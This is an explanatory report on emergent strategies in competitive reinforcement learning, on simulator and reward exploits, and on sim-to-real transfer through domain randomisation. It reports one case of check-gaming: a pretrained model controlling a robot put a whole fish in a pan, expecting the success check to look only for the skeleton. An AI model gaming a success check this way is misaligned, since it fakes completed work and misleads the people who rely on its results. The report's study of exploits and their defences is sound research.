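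To see what agents would do without an opponent, the researchers trained other agents with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. These agents moved boxes a lot when the reward was only for new box positions, but much less when it was for novelty in anything they could observe. According to OpenAI's post on the project, the movements of the agents rewarded for novelty looked undirected, while the hide-and-seek agents built recognisable shelters. With competition, therefore, the designers did not have to specify which kinds of novelty were interesting.

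### Why a seeker can surf on a box

A person standing on a crate can't push it across a floor just by pushing against it with their feet, because the crate pushes back on the person equally hard and the two forces cancel out. In hide-and-seek, however, the move action applies a force to the agent as if from outside, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. If the agent stands on a box and grabs it, the two move together:

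acceleration = (force of the move action − friction from the floor) / (mass of agent + mass of box)

To surf, a seeker drags a box next to a ramp that the hiders have locked. It climbs the ramp, steps onto the box, grabs hold of it, and pushes itself towards the fort. The seeker rides the box to the edge of the fort and jumps in.

The opportunity came from the action rule the designers had written, so a more accurate contact solver wouldn't have removed it. It also depended on the hiders locking the ramps at the edge of the field instead of putting them out of reach. The boxes are too high to climb without a ramp, and the seekers can still climb a locked ramp even though they can't move it.

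### What the designers expected

Quanta Magazine reports that the team had predicted running, chasing and fort building, and that the first four strategies didn't surprise them. The evidence that they foresaw ramp use and ramp defence is weaker, because people can find a result unsurprising without having predicted it. Still, the designers included movable ramps in a world full of walls and boxes, so they very likely had climbing in mind.

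The designers may have based some of their expectations on earlier training runs. The paper's note on contributions credits Ingmar Kanitscheider with the first results on tool use, and credits him and Bowen Baker with creating the final environment. If the work happened in that order, the team had seen agents use tools before it settled on the final rules. The recollections are also not a forecast written down before the run.

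The evidence that the designers were surprised is clearer. Baker and colleagues write in their paper that they had believed ramp defence would be the last stage. Baker told Quanta that the team was "definitely surprised" by box surfing, and OpenAI's post refers to strategies "we did not know our environment supported". These statements call for some caution because surprise makes a good story, but in making them the designers also admitted that they had misjudged their own environment.

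### What happens without walls

Much of the environment changes at random from game to game. The team reduced this variety in steps, keeping the batch size the same, and counted the stages that still appeared.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
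| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2, with boxes as shields |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2, with boxes as shields |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

With random walls, all six stages appeared even when there was one agent per team and a fixed set of boxes. Without walls, the progression stopped at four stages, or at two with one agent per team. In two of these one-against-one versions, hiders learned a different strategy of running away while carrying a box as a movable shield.

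Baker and colleagues present the table as evidence that variety helps agents discover tool use, which earns more reward only after a very specific series of actions. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate variety, because walls also reduce the number of boxes a hider needs to build a fort. A fairer test would use the same arrangement of walls in every game. The table also omits a version with walls and fixed starting positions, so it can't show how much the starting positions matter in the full game.

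Changing the minimum number of elongated boxes, or giving each agent its own locks instead of team locks, could drastically increase the number of games agents needed to learn the same skills.

### Changing a rule to change a strategy

A simpler version of the game has two boxes, one ramp, and a corner room with one or two doors. Hiders learn to block the doors with the boxes, and seekers learn to drag the ramp to the wall and jump in. In this version, agents can lock boxes but not ramps, so the hiders pull the ramp into the room before they block the doors.

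*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) uses a similar room but lets hiders lock the ramp. The hiders either bring the ramp indoors or push it far from the wall and lock it there. This later version also has different numbers of boxes and seekers, but the second defence depends on the lock. Bringing the only ramp indoors is more thorough, because it leaves the seekers no way to climb onto a box and surf.

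The OpenAI team also added food to the game. In the first version, five pellets lay close together in the middle of the field, and hiders could eat only while every hider was out of sight. As the designers had hoped, the hiders moved their forts to the food. In a harder version, each pellet disappeared when a hider came close and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square, so the hiders needed a fort around the whole square.

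| Side of the food square, as a share of the field's side | What hiders learned | Training samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | a fort around the whole square | 15 billion |
| 1/5 | a fort around the whole square | 45 billion |
| 1/4 | a small fort for themselves, ignoring the food | – |

A modest change in one number therefore led hiders to abandon a goal that the designers added. The result doesn't show whether building the large fort was no longer the best strategy or had only become too hard to discover. Training time had already tripled between the first two sizes, so the second explanation is plausible.

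In the last food game, the designers replaced hiding with a contest over food. Fifty pellets lay in a central square two-thirds as wide as the field. The seekers earned a reward of 3 for each pellet they collected, and the hiders lost the same amount. Three hiders had seven elongated boxes and 100 preparation steps to protect the food from two seekers. The designers expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible.

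After about 70 billion samples, the hiders had learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and wall them in with boxes, instead of building such a fort. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then quickly fetched a box without blocking the others' way out. Baker and colleagues call this behaviour "completely surprising to us".

In hindsight, the strategy makes sense. A fort around the whole food square would need barriers totalling more than two and a half times the width of the field, whereas a corner already provides two sides and needs only a few boxes. The frozen seekers couldn't move themselves, but other agents could still push them. As with surfing, the designers had specified what an agent could do without considering everything that could happen to its body.

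The researchers then varied a penalty for hiders who came too close to the outer wall. In the original version, the penalty applied only after the preparation phase. With no penalty, the hiders learned to trap the seekers in half as many samples, and one hider stayed inside the trap with them. When the penalty applied throughout the episode, training took twice as long, and the hiders stayed near the middle and used a long box to push the seekers away. The hiders learned trapping in all three versions, so the penalty changed how they did it and how long they took to learn, but didn't produce the fort.

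### The same environment with different training

How far agents progressed depended on the training batch size as well as the environment. The team's default batch contained 64,000 pieces of play, each ten steps long. In a test of training speed, agents trained with this batch size took 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach ramp defence. With batches of 32,000, they needed only slightly more games. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, they didn't reach ramp defence within the number of games the team allowed.

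The value function, whose predictions PPO compares with the reward that follows, had a similar effect. In the main experiment, it received the full state, including objects and opponents the agent couldn't see, while the policy used only the agent's own observations. When the team restricted the value function to those observations too, agents trained with the same amount of compute never progressed beyond using ramps.

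Full information probably helps because it removes some of the luck from the comparison. Suppose a seeker is approaching from behind a wall when a hider moves a box. A value function that can't take the seeker into account will predict too much reward, and the program will wrongly attribute the loss that follows to the move.

These tests kept the objects, rules and reward the same, yet some agents never learned to defend against ramps. If the OpenAI team had trained with a quarter of the batch size, it might have concluded that the environment supported only three strategies. The absence of new strategies in a training run is therefore weak evidence that the environment supports no others.

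### A bounded game that still surprised its designers

Baker and colleagues call the strategy space of their game "inherently bounded" and think that agents probably won't go beyond the six stages. On this view, the designers had a great deal of control. They supplied the boxes, ramps, locks and unrewarded preparation time, and every strategy uses these in ways the rules allow. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist who was not involved, told Quanta Magazine that he saw no groundbreaking methods in the work, and questioned whether it was surprising after earlier successes in the video games Dota and StarCraft.

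The designers wrote or chose every rule but didn't know all the strategies those rules allowed. They wrongly expected ramp defence to be the last stage. Their later view that six stages are the limit may be correct, but it is the same kind of judgement as that earlier expectation.

The experiment is strong evidence that designers limit what agents can do, and good evidence that changing a rule can redirect a strategy. It is much weaker evidence that designers can choose the new strategy in advance. The food-protection game shows this most clearly, because the team designed it to produce one behaviour and got another.

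More careful checking might have revealed surfing before training. Unity recommends that designers control an agent by hand before training it. Someone who did this in hide-and-seek and tried to move while standing on a box would have discovered surfing in seconds. But it is hard to know which of the many possible situations to try, and the agents needed about 380 million games to find this one.

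### What the agents could do in other tasks

To test whether hide-and-seek had taught the agents anything they could reuse, the team trained them further on five new tasks and compared them with untrained agents and with agents that had practised exploring for its own sake.

| Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| lock a box and return to the start | slightly better than both groups |
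| lock four boxes in an unknown order | slightly better than both groups |
| put boxes on marked sites | slightly better than both groups |
| count boxes that have moved out of sight | slightly worse than the exploring agents |
| build a shelter around a cylinder | same final reward as untrained agents, but slower learning |

The shelter result is the most striking because the hiders were best at building shelters. Agents from the first stage, before any tool use, also did about as well on the building tasks as agents from later stages. Memory did improve with training, and agents from the sixth stage scored 20% higher than agents from the first on the task of locking a box and returning. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too entangled with the original game for further training to separate them.

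Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution can, or to produce agents that solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. The shelter test supports the view that the agents were fitted to one niche. When the designers shaped a strategy for one game, they didn't necessarily create a general skill.

### Do the strategies appear again?

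The closest replication is by Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, a paper about software for very large training runs. They used the same environment, policy network and PPO settings, and reported the same four stages up to ramp defence. Their system reached that stage up to five times faster than OpenAI's. When they doubled the area of the field but kept the same computing resources, reaching the stage took almost twice as long, but agents still learned to lock the ramps. The replication isn't fully independent, because Yi Wu worked on both projects. The reported progression stops at the fourth stage, so it provides no evidence about surfing.

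*AutoDIME* (2022) reports all four stages in a slightly modified version of the single-room game, where a program called a teacher chose the environments. The full progression it plots comes from a single random seed. Together with the single-room results in the 2023 work on subgame curricula, these findings suggest that the rules dependably produce the first four stages, but they don't show how reliably agents discover surfing.

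In *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) used Unity's ML-Agents and let the agents fly. Flight made ramps useless, which removed the reason for two of the original strategies. The researchers therefore replaced the ramps with windows and doorways that hiders could block. The hiders learned to shut themselves in, and the seekers learned to fly through open windows.

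Kamal and colleagues claim that their hiders learned to build shelters after 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million in OpenAI's original, but the original figure counts episodes of 240 steps, which makes 6 billion steps. They also rewarded hiders for closing a door or window and took them through four levels of increasing difficulty. When hiders trained without these levels for 3.3 million steps, they learned only to run away. Because Kamal and colleagues rewarded shelter-building directly, it is not an emergent strategy in the sense used for the original.

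*Visual Hide and Seek* (2019) likewise found that hiders with different abilities learned different strategies. Weaknesses could even help, because a hider that was too strong had less need to learn about its surroundings.

In a more recent version, *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used a pretrained model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to control one hider and one seeker instead of training agents from scratch. The model received generated images of the game, acted by writing short programs, and kept notes on what had worked for later rounds. Each round had five games. Hiders built a shelter by round 4 (at most 20 games), and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10 (at most 50 games).

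Chi and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as a direct comparison of learning efficiency, because the model had already learned about objects, tools and geometry. Its training data probably also included descriptions of the 2019 experiment, which received a lot of attention. Their result shows that a pretrained agent can quickly turn such knowledge into physical actions. It is weaker evidence about whether the rules alone would lead an agent to invent the strategies. Pretraining also changes what a designer has to predict, since an agent's strategies now depend partly on what it learned before entering the environment.

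### Competition between robots

Later work has extended competitive training to realistic robot bodies. *HARL-A* (2025) put wheeled rovers and four-legged ANYmal robots into a sumo contest in Isaac Lab. The rovers learned to aim for the ANYmals' legs, and the ANYmals learned to drag rovers out of the ring with their limbs. Both played the same contest, so designers can also influence a robot's strategy through their choice of body.

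Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained drones to race against each other and rewarded them for winning. The drones learned to fly fast, overtake and block, and the team tested them in simulation and on real hardware. The drones did better than those trained the usual way, alone and rewarded for progress along the course, especially when there were obstacles. However, the two methods differ in both the reward and the presence of opponents, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more, although a drone does need an opponent to learn blocking.

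Team games with real robots are still rare. *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (2026) describes a game in which several teams of robots must cooperate and compete. The researchers trained the policies in PyBullet, tested them in a second simulator, Gazebo, and transferred them to physical robots. They guided the learning to make it more efficient, and developed a new way of choosing starting states to deal with differences between simulated and real interactions.

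## How do agents exploit faults in a simulation, and what stops them?

In an exploit, an agent gains reward through a fault or gap in the environment, in a way the designer did not intend. Some exploits, such as box surfing in hide-and-seek, are moves that the rules allow but nobody foresaw. Others rely on numerical errors in the physics engine, or on a reward or success check that gives the wrong result.

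Many of the best-known cases come from digital evolution, in which a program scores a population of creatures, copies the high scorers with random changes, and repeats. The score, called fitness, serves the same purpose as the total reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results, chosen from 90 submissions. Most are anecdotes without counts or controlled comparisons. They are good evidence that an exploit happened, but they don't show how common exploits are, because the collection leaves out uneventful runs.

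### Moves that the rules allow

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, together with the networks that moved their joints. He scored walkers by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further.

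A rough calculation explains why height paid. If a uniform pole of height H tips over without its foot slipping, its centre moves sideways by H/2, so over ten seconds:

average speed = (H/2) / 10 = H/20

A four-metre-tall pole with no control scores 0.2 metres per second by falling over, and doubling its height doubles the score. A walker has to coordinate several joints to score as much.

The physics was correct, and the creatures did cover the ground. The fault was in the starting state, which gave tall bodies potential energy they could use by falling. Sims fixed this by letting each creature fall and settle before scoring began. Height was also an advantage in *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (Sims, 1994), where creatures competed for control of a cube. Some evolved to be very tall and fell on the cube before their opponents arrived.

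### Gains from numerical error

Sims first simulated swimming with a simple Euler method, which can add energy at every step. The error grows as a part oscillates faster, so creatures that quickly twitched small body parts shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. Some of his jumpers used a collision bug that threw them into the air when two corners of their own bodies touched in a certain way. The version Sims published used a more accurate integrator and shortened the time step when bodies overlapped too deeply.

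Nick Cheney's team later evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, their simulator used a longer time step for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, whose lowest cells sank into the floor between steps. The engine pushed them out again, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The design mistake was to let a robot's body determine how accurately the engine simulated it. The team increased damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed the formula for the time step, but the account doesn't show which of these changes mattered.

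Game engines have such faults too. In the video game NERO, players put up walls to teach evolving robots to go around obstacles. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots went around the walls.

These are all anecdotes. The best measurements concern a fault that no policy had learned to exploit. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded every physics step while testing trained robot policies on standard simulated tasks. In one task, a robot places a can in a basket, and sometimes the can then flies out. In one episode, the can accelerated from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single step while the robot wasn't touching it.

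Across 99 such events, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 millimetres between the can and the basket. In the 35 episodes that the team traced, the parts in question were actually a median of 15 millimetres apart. The engine removed the imaginary overlap in one step of four milliseconds:

exit speed ≈ overlap / time step = 0.0215 / 0.004 ≈ 5.4 metres per second

A fixed threshold in the distance calculation caused the measured change in speed of 4.4 metres per second. PhysX 5.3.1 treats any triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres as having no area, and small pieces of a thin basket wall are smaller than that. Version 5.4.0 lowers the limit to about 0.06 square millimetres.

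On five container tasks, 59 of one policy's episodes contained an unexplained jump in speed. The team replayed them with the same actions but a gentler separation. Of the 40 that had failed, 21 now succeeded, so the fault had often spoiled a good placement. But a can may also land back in the basket after being ejected, and of the 19 that had succeeded, 10 now failed. An agent in training would have been rewarded for those 10, and training could have made such ejections more frequent.

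### Success checks that misread the state

Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, and first scored them by the maximum height of their centre of gravity. Typical creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some scored well as tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. This stopped the towers, but some creatures now scored almost ten times as much by somersaulting. They had a heavy head on a long pole, kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. These creatures scored well without jumping, whereas Sims's falling creatures did travel.

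A pretrained model can try to exploit a check it was never trained on. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 control a robot that had to fillet a fish and put the skeleton in a separate pan. The model put the whole uncut fish in that pan, expecting the check to look only for the skeleton. The check also measured where the meat was, so it gave no reward. This single reported episode doesn't show how often models do this.

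Checks can also reject good work. In the same project, an early football check counted goals just inside the post as misses. A barcode task scored an untouched shelf higher than a partly scanned one, so an agent that had not yet learned the task would do best by doing nothing.

### Why training finds what testers miss

Suppose that a fault occurs by chance in one episode out of a million. The chance of meeting it at least once in n episodes is:

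1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in one episode in a million, a tester who watches 1,000 episodes has a 0.1% chance of seeing it, while a training run of 10 million episodes has a 99.995% chance of encountering it. If the fault brings extra reward, the algorithm then makes the actions that led to it more likely, so it recurs sooner. In an evolving population, a type of creature whose share doubles every generation grows from one in a thousand to nearly the whole population in ten generations.

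Many faults also give an agent a small advantage before it exploits them fully. A soft robot with slightly fewer cells gets a slightly longer time step and drifts a little further, so selection can approach the full exploit gradually. Human testers, meanwhile, tend to use a simulation as its designers intended, and rarely make a character twitch one limb or press two corners of its body together.

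Lehman and colleagues describe a case from outside physics, in which an evolved player of the Atari game Q*bert found an unknown bug and used it to raise the best published score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. People had played the game for decades without finding the bug, and the developers of another version hadn't known about it either.

Agents exploit a fault only if their actions can reach it and exploiting it raises their reward or fitness before training settles on another strategy. Sims therefore overstated the case when he concluded that evolving creatures would inevitably find any energy leak. Box surfing appeared only late in training, so a run without exploits doesn't prove that the environment is free of faults.

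### Smaller steps and better contact models

Smaller time steps reduce integration errors and stop objects from sinking deep into the floor between checks, but halving the step doubles the computing. They don't stop a tall creature from falling over, since accurate physics allows falling. They could also make the can fly faster. If PhysX removed the same false overlap in one millisecond instead of four, the formula above would give 21.5 metres per second.

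Zhou and colleagues compared engines and settings by placing the can in the basket at 300 positions, without a robot, and counting how often the engine threw it.

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, as in the benchmark | 91% | 8.8 |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.9 |
| PhysX, more solver rounds | 90% | 16.8 |
| PhysX, separation speed at most 1 m/s | 65% | 1.4 |
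| PhysX, separation speed at most 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.1 |
| MuJoCo, default contacts | 5% | 0.6 |
| MuJoCo, stiffer contacts | 42% | 2.0 |

More solver rounds nearly doubled the speed, probably because the solver then corrected the false overlap more completely. MuJoCo did much better because its soft contacts spread the correction over about ten time steps, but they also let objects sink into each other. Stiffer contacts brought back many of the throws, so a designer can't prevent them through the choice of engine alone.

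Repairing the threshold worked best. In 100 new episodes on the five container tasks, successes by one policy, LingBot-VA, rose from 89 to 98, and episodes with an unexplained jump fell from 12 to none. Its results on 39 other tasks hardly changed, going from 721 successes to 719 out of 780. But the repair required tracing the fault to one line of the engine, and it fixes only that fault. In another benchmark, objects stuck to open grippers for a different reason, and the team has not fixed that problem.

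In the one direct account of an improved physical model leading to a new exploit, William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The evolutionary search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed their model to forbid this, but the next results had very low energy and broke another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. This is an anecdote, but it illustrates the risk that any patch that removes the best exploit will leave the second best available.

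### Limits and penalties

Limits restrict a fault's effects without requiring anyone to find its cause. The separation-speed limit in the table stops the can from being ejected when the engine detects an overlap, but it also affects ordinary contacts. When Zhou and colleagues kept a limit of 1 metre per second on for whole episodes, LingBot-VA's success on another basket task fell from 90% to 50%. When they applied it only to the ejected object, from 0.1 seconds before the event to 0.2 seconds after it, the limit changed none of 133 control episodes. This works for replaying a recording, but during training nobody knows 0.1 seconds ahead that a fault will occur.

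A designer could instead watch for energy that comes from nowhere. The team's detector compares an object's speed with the speed it could have gained by falling:

free-fall speed = √(2 × g × height dropped)

The detector flags an object that moves faster than 3 metres per second, provided that the motion began at a contact and the robot didn't cause it. The threshold is above 2 metres per second because an object reaches about that speed when it drops 0.2 metres. On the can task, engineers who reviewed the clips agreed with 37 of 40 flags. On two other benchmarks, only 26% and 30% of the flags they checked were correct.

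That matters if flags lead to penalties. Let g be the extra reward from an exploit, p the penalty, q the chance that the detector flags an exploiting episode, and f the chance that it flags an honest one. The exploit stops paying only if:

p × (q − f) > g

If an exploit earns 2 extra points per episode, and a detector flags half of the episodes that use it and 5% of those that don't, the penalty has to exceed about 4.4 points to outweigh the gain. At that level, agents that don't use the exploit lose about 0.22 points per episode to false alarms. A detector that mostly flags legitimate motion may teach an agent to avoid touching things.

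Penalties are safer where the forbidden state is easy to recognise, as with OpenAI's penalty for leaving the hide-and-seek field. They can still change a behaviour without ending it. The wall penalty in the food-protection game, for example, changed how the hiders trapped the seekers but didn't stop them from doing so.

### Randomisation, stricter checks and deliberate attacks

Domain randomisation varies the physics, objects or appearance between episodes, so that a policy can't depend on one exact setting. Suppose the intended behaviour returns 1, while an exploit returns 5 in the worlds where it works and 0 elsewhere. If the agent can't tell the worlds apart, randomisation makes the exploit worse on average only if it works in fewer than a fifth of them. PhysX threw the can from about nine in ten positions, whether it weighed 10 grams or 100. That is far more than a fifth, so varying the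 can's position and mass would not have protected a training run.

The documented successes of randomisation against exploits come from outside physics. In one experiment, simulated agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The two always appeared in turn, so the agents evolved to alternate between eating and not eating. Randomising the order solved the problem. Randomisation worked less well for Charles Ofria, who wanted to remove mutants from a population of self-copying programs if they copied themselves faster than their parents. He first tested each mutant separately on fixed inputs, but the programs evolved to respond to those inputs by not copying at all. When he randomised the inputs, the programs performed the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, and some still passed the test. He finally compared each program's copying rate with its ancestors'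 during the main run. Randomisation can also slow learning, as a wider range of starting states did for most of the walkers that Reda and colleagues tested.

The obvious fix for misread states is a stricter check, but each added condition can exclude a valid solution. Aggarwal and Welleck compute success from the physical state and test each check on scenes built for that purpose, such as an untouched or half-finished task. A check for putting a ball in a cup should reject a cup placed upside down over the ball, but should not require the ball to rest in the exact centre.

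A check of only the final state also can't distinguish a can that the robot placed from one that flew out and fell back in. Checking the whole motion is slow. The monitor that Zhou and colleagues built adds 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds of computing to every physics step. At 10 extra milliseconds per step, a billion steps would take nearly four months longer on a single process.

In adversarial testing, testers search for exploits before an agent finds them in training. Coding agents attacked Aggarwal and Welleck's 25 simulations using only actions the robot was allowed to take, and found a real defect in about three quarters of them. In one, pushing a football into the turf launched it at high speed. Testers can repeat an attack after a repair to confirm that it no longer works, but other exploits may remain. Each attack adds to the testers' work, and an agent in training will usually try more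 attacks than the testers did.

Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to watch their simulated solutions regularly. Doing so would have exposed Krcah's somersaults at once. It is less useful for the flying can, because the false contact that launches the can lasts a single physics step between two video frames, so a viewer sees the can leave the basket but can't see why.

### Exploit or discovery?

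One objection to this vocabulary is that an exploit and a discovery differ only in what the designer wanted. Sims, for example, treated his falling creatures as a problem and changed the test. In 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had to score a goal with a simulated humanoid that couldn't stay standing, and it designed a kick that struck the ball while the robot fell. Aggarwal and Welleck counted this as a success and described it as intriguing.

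The same ambiguity appears with a robot arm whose gripper researchers had disabled so that it could only push a box. A search program found ways of hitting the box that forced the fingers open, after which they held it firmly. This defeated the experiment, but the same behaviour would be useful in a robot with a damaged gripper. In another project, a program searched for ways for a six-legged robot to walk, including the supposedly impossible case where no foot ever touched the ground. It found a way for the robot to flip onto its back and walk on its elbows, which counted as a discovery because the team had asked for variety.

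A common reply is that some of these cases can be settled by asking whether the strategy would work in the real world. Twitching would not propel a real swimmer at those speeds, and a wiggle would not carry a robot up a smooth wall. Falling, forcing a gripper open and walking on elbows break no physical law, so they could work on a real machine. This test distinguishes strategies that exploit numerical error from nearly all others, and it doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

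Testing whether a behaviour would work in reality doesn't separate wanted behaviour from unwanted behaviour. A real pole with a heavy head could earn Krcah's jumping score too. Behaviour can also work in one real setting and be useless elsewhere. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real, reconfigurable chip to distinguish two electrical signals. It did so perfectly, but only on that chip and at the temperature of that laboratory. The circuit depended on peculiarities of the chip's manufacture, and it got worse when he switched off parts that weren't connected to it. The test doesn't apply to a game character that will never have a real body, so whether a wall-climbing robot is a bug or a feature there depends only on the designer's purpose.

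## Does what is learned in simulation hold outside it?

A physically realistic strategy can still fail when conditions differ from those in training. Suppose an episode of Unity's tutorial starts with the ball one unit from the edge of the platform, rolling outwards at 3 units per second. If the policy immediately brakes with full force, the ball stops within about 0.63 units. A ball twice as heavy as the one used in training would need about 1.26 units, so the same policy would let it roll off the edge.

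A ball can also roll as skilfully as it did in training but go to the wrong place. If the designer had left the cube at the same spot in every training episode, a policy that rolled to that spot and ignored the cube would have earned the full reward. If someone then moved the cube, the ball would roll just as competently to the old spot. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent pursues something that always coincided with the intended goal in training, instead of the goal itself. The tutorial avoids the problem by moving the cube after every episode.

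### Training in many slightly different worlds

Moving a policy from a simulation to a real robot is called sim-to-real transfer, and domain randomisation is one of the main ways to keep a skill working after the move. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI used it to train the five-fingered Shadow Dexterous Hand to turn a block to a requested orientation. The policy earned reward for reducing the angle between the block and the target, plus 5 for reaching the target, and lost 20 for dropping the block. Turning the block away from the target lost as much reward as turning it back gained, so the policy could not build up reward by rocking the block back and forth.

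The team's MuJoCo model was only a rough copy of the hand. It applied torque directly to the joints, whereas the real hand pulls on tendons, and it treated soft surfaces as rigid. The team therefore trained the policy in a whole family of simulations:

1. Engineers measure the real hand and set the simulation's values as close to it as they can.
2. At the start of each episode, a program draws new values around those settings. Block size varies by 5% either way, friction by 30% and masses by 50%, while joint damping ranges from 0.3 to 3 times its measured value. The values then stay fixed until the episode ends.
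3. During the episode, the program adds noise to the observations, delays actions and pushes the block with small random forces. These stand in for effects that the engine doesn't model.
4. The policy never observes the values that the program drew. PPO adjusts it to raise its average return across all these worlds.

On the real hand, the team counted how many targets each policy reached in a row, up to 50, before it dropped the block or ran out of time. Each policy had ten trials, and the team alternated between policies in case the robot's condition changed.

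| Training included | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| all randomisation | 13 | 18.8 |
| all except observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| all except varied physics | 2 | 3.5 |
| all except unmodelled effects | 2 | 3.5 |
| no randomisation | 0 | 1.1 |

Randomisation made the difference between a policy that worked on the robot and one that didn't, but it didn't close the gap between simulation and the robot. The fully randomised policy reached a median of 50 in simulation, while its results on the robot ranged from 1 to 50.

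### How randomisation changes the strategy

Varied physics can also make a different strategy the best one. Suppose two fingertips hold a block of mass m, each pressing with force N, and friction has to carry the weight:

N ≥ m × g / (2μ)

In the least favourable of OpenAI's simulated worlds, the block's mass is 1.5 times the measured value and friction is 0.7 times, so the grip has to be 1.5/0.7, or about 2.1, times as strong. A policy with no memory must grip that hard in every world if it has to hold the block in all of them. A policy with memory can start with a firm grip and then loosen it based on how the block moves. Neither strategy has an advantage in a single fixed simulation, where the right force is always the same.

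The experiments fit this simplified calculation. Without randomisation, policies with and without memory learned the task equally fast and well. With randomisation, the policy with memory did better in simulation. On the real hand, it reached a median of 13 targets, compared with 3 to 3.5 for policies without memory, though these tests took place at different times, so changes to the hand may explain some of the difference. After the policy had handled a block for five seconds, its memory could be used to predict with 80% accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average, even though nobody had rewarded the policy for estimating size.

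Some of the emergent strategies also carried over to the robot. In both simulation and reality, the hand pinched the block between its fingertips, moved its fingers around it one after another, and used gravity to help turn it. Andrychowicz and colleagues had not used human demonstrations or rewarded any particular grasp. For precise grips, the policy tended to use the little finger, which has an extra joint on this hand, rather than the index or middle finger that people would use.

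A sphere was much harder to rotate than the block, and the hand managed only a few rotations in a row. The team suspected this was because it hadn't varied any settings for rolling, or because a rolling object is more sensitive to small flaws in the hand. The block sometimes caught on a screw hole that the simulation didn't contain.

### Letting a program widen the ranges

Hand-tuned ranges took OpenAI months of work and didn't last. When the team ran its 2018 policy again after modifying the hand and the rest of the equipment, the median fell from 13 targets to 2. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, handed the choice of ranges to a program. They called the method automatic domain randomisation:

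1. Every physical value starts at its measured setting, with no variation.
2. The program picks one value, such as friction, and sets it to the top or bottom of its current range. It draws all the others at random from theirs.
3. It records how many targets the policy reaches, and averages the results once it has enough of them.
4. If the average is above an upper threshold, the program moves that end of the range outwards by a fixed amount. If it is below a lower threshold, the program moves the end inwards.
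5. Training continues on the new ranges, and the program tests another value.

By the end of training on the Rubik's cube, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres.

On the older block task, Akkaya and colleagues compared this method with manually set ranges, using the same training time and settings. The two policies did about equally well in simulation, averaging 40.5 targets with automatic ranges and 42.5 with manual ones. On the real hand, the automatic policy averaged 13.3 and the manual one 2.7, so a good score in simulation did not reliably indicate success on the robot. The comparison somewhat favours the automatic method, because the manual ranges were the ones from 2018 and nobody had retuned them for the modified hand.

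For the Rubik's cube, existing software computed the sequence of moves, and the policy only had to carry them out. Each trial required 43 moves, counting both face turns and flips of the whole cube. Cameras tracked the cube's position, and in most tests sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces.

| Training | Face angles from | Mean moves | Half the sequence | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
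| hand-set ranges, two weeks | sensors | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| automatic, two weeks | sensors | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| automatic, several months | sensors | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| automatic, several months, widest ranges | sensors | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| same policy as the row above | cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

Each row is based on ten trials, so the best policy's 20% is two successes, compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. Wider ranges don't explain the whole improvement, because the long runs also used more computing power and the team changed the simulation and the network along the way.

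The hand's camera system depended on randomisation even more. Without it, the network that estimated the cube's orientation was off by about 4 degrees in simulated images and 129 degrees in real ones. Two orientations picked at random differ by about 127 degrees on average, so on real images the network was no better than guessing. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 degrees in simulated images and 7.8 degrees in real ones.

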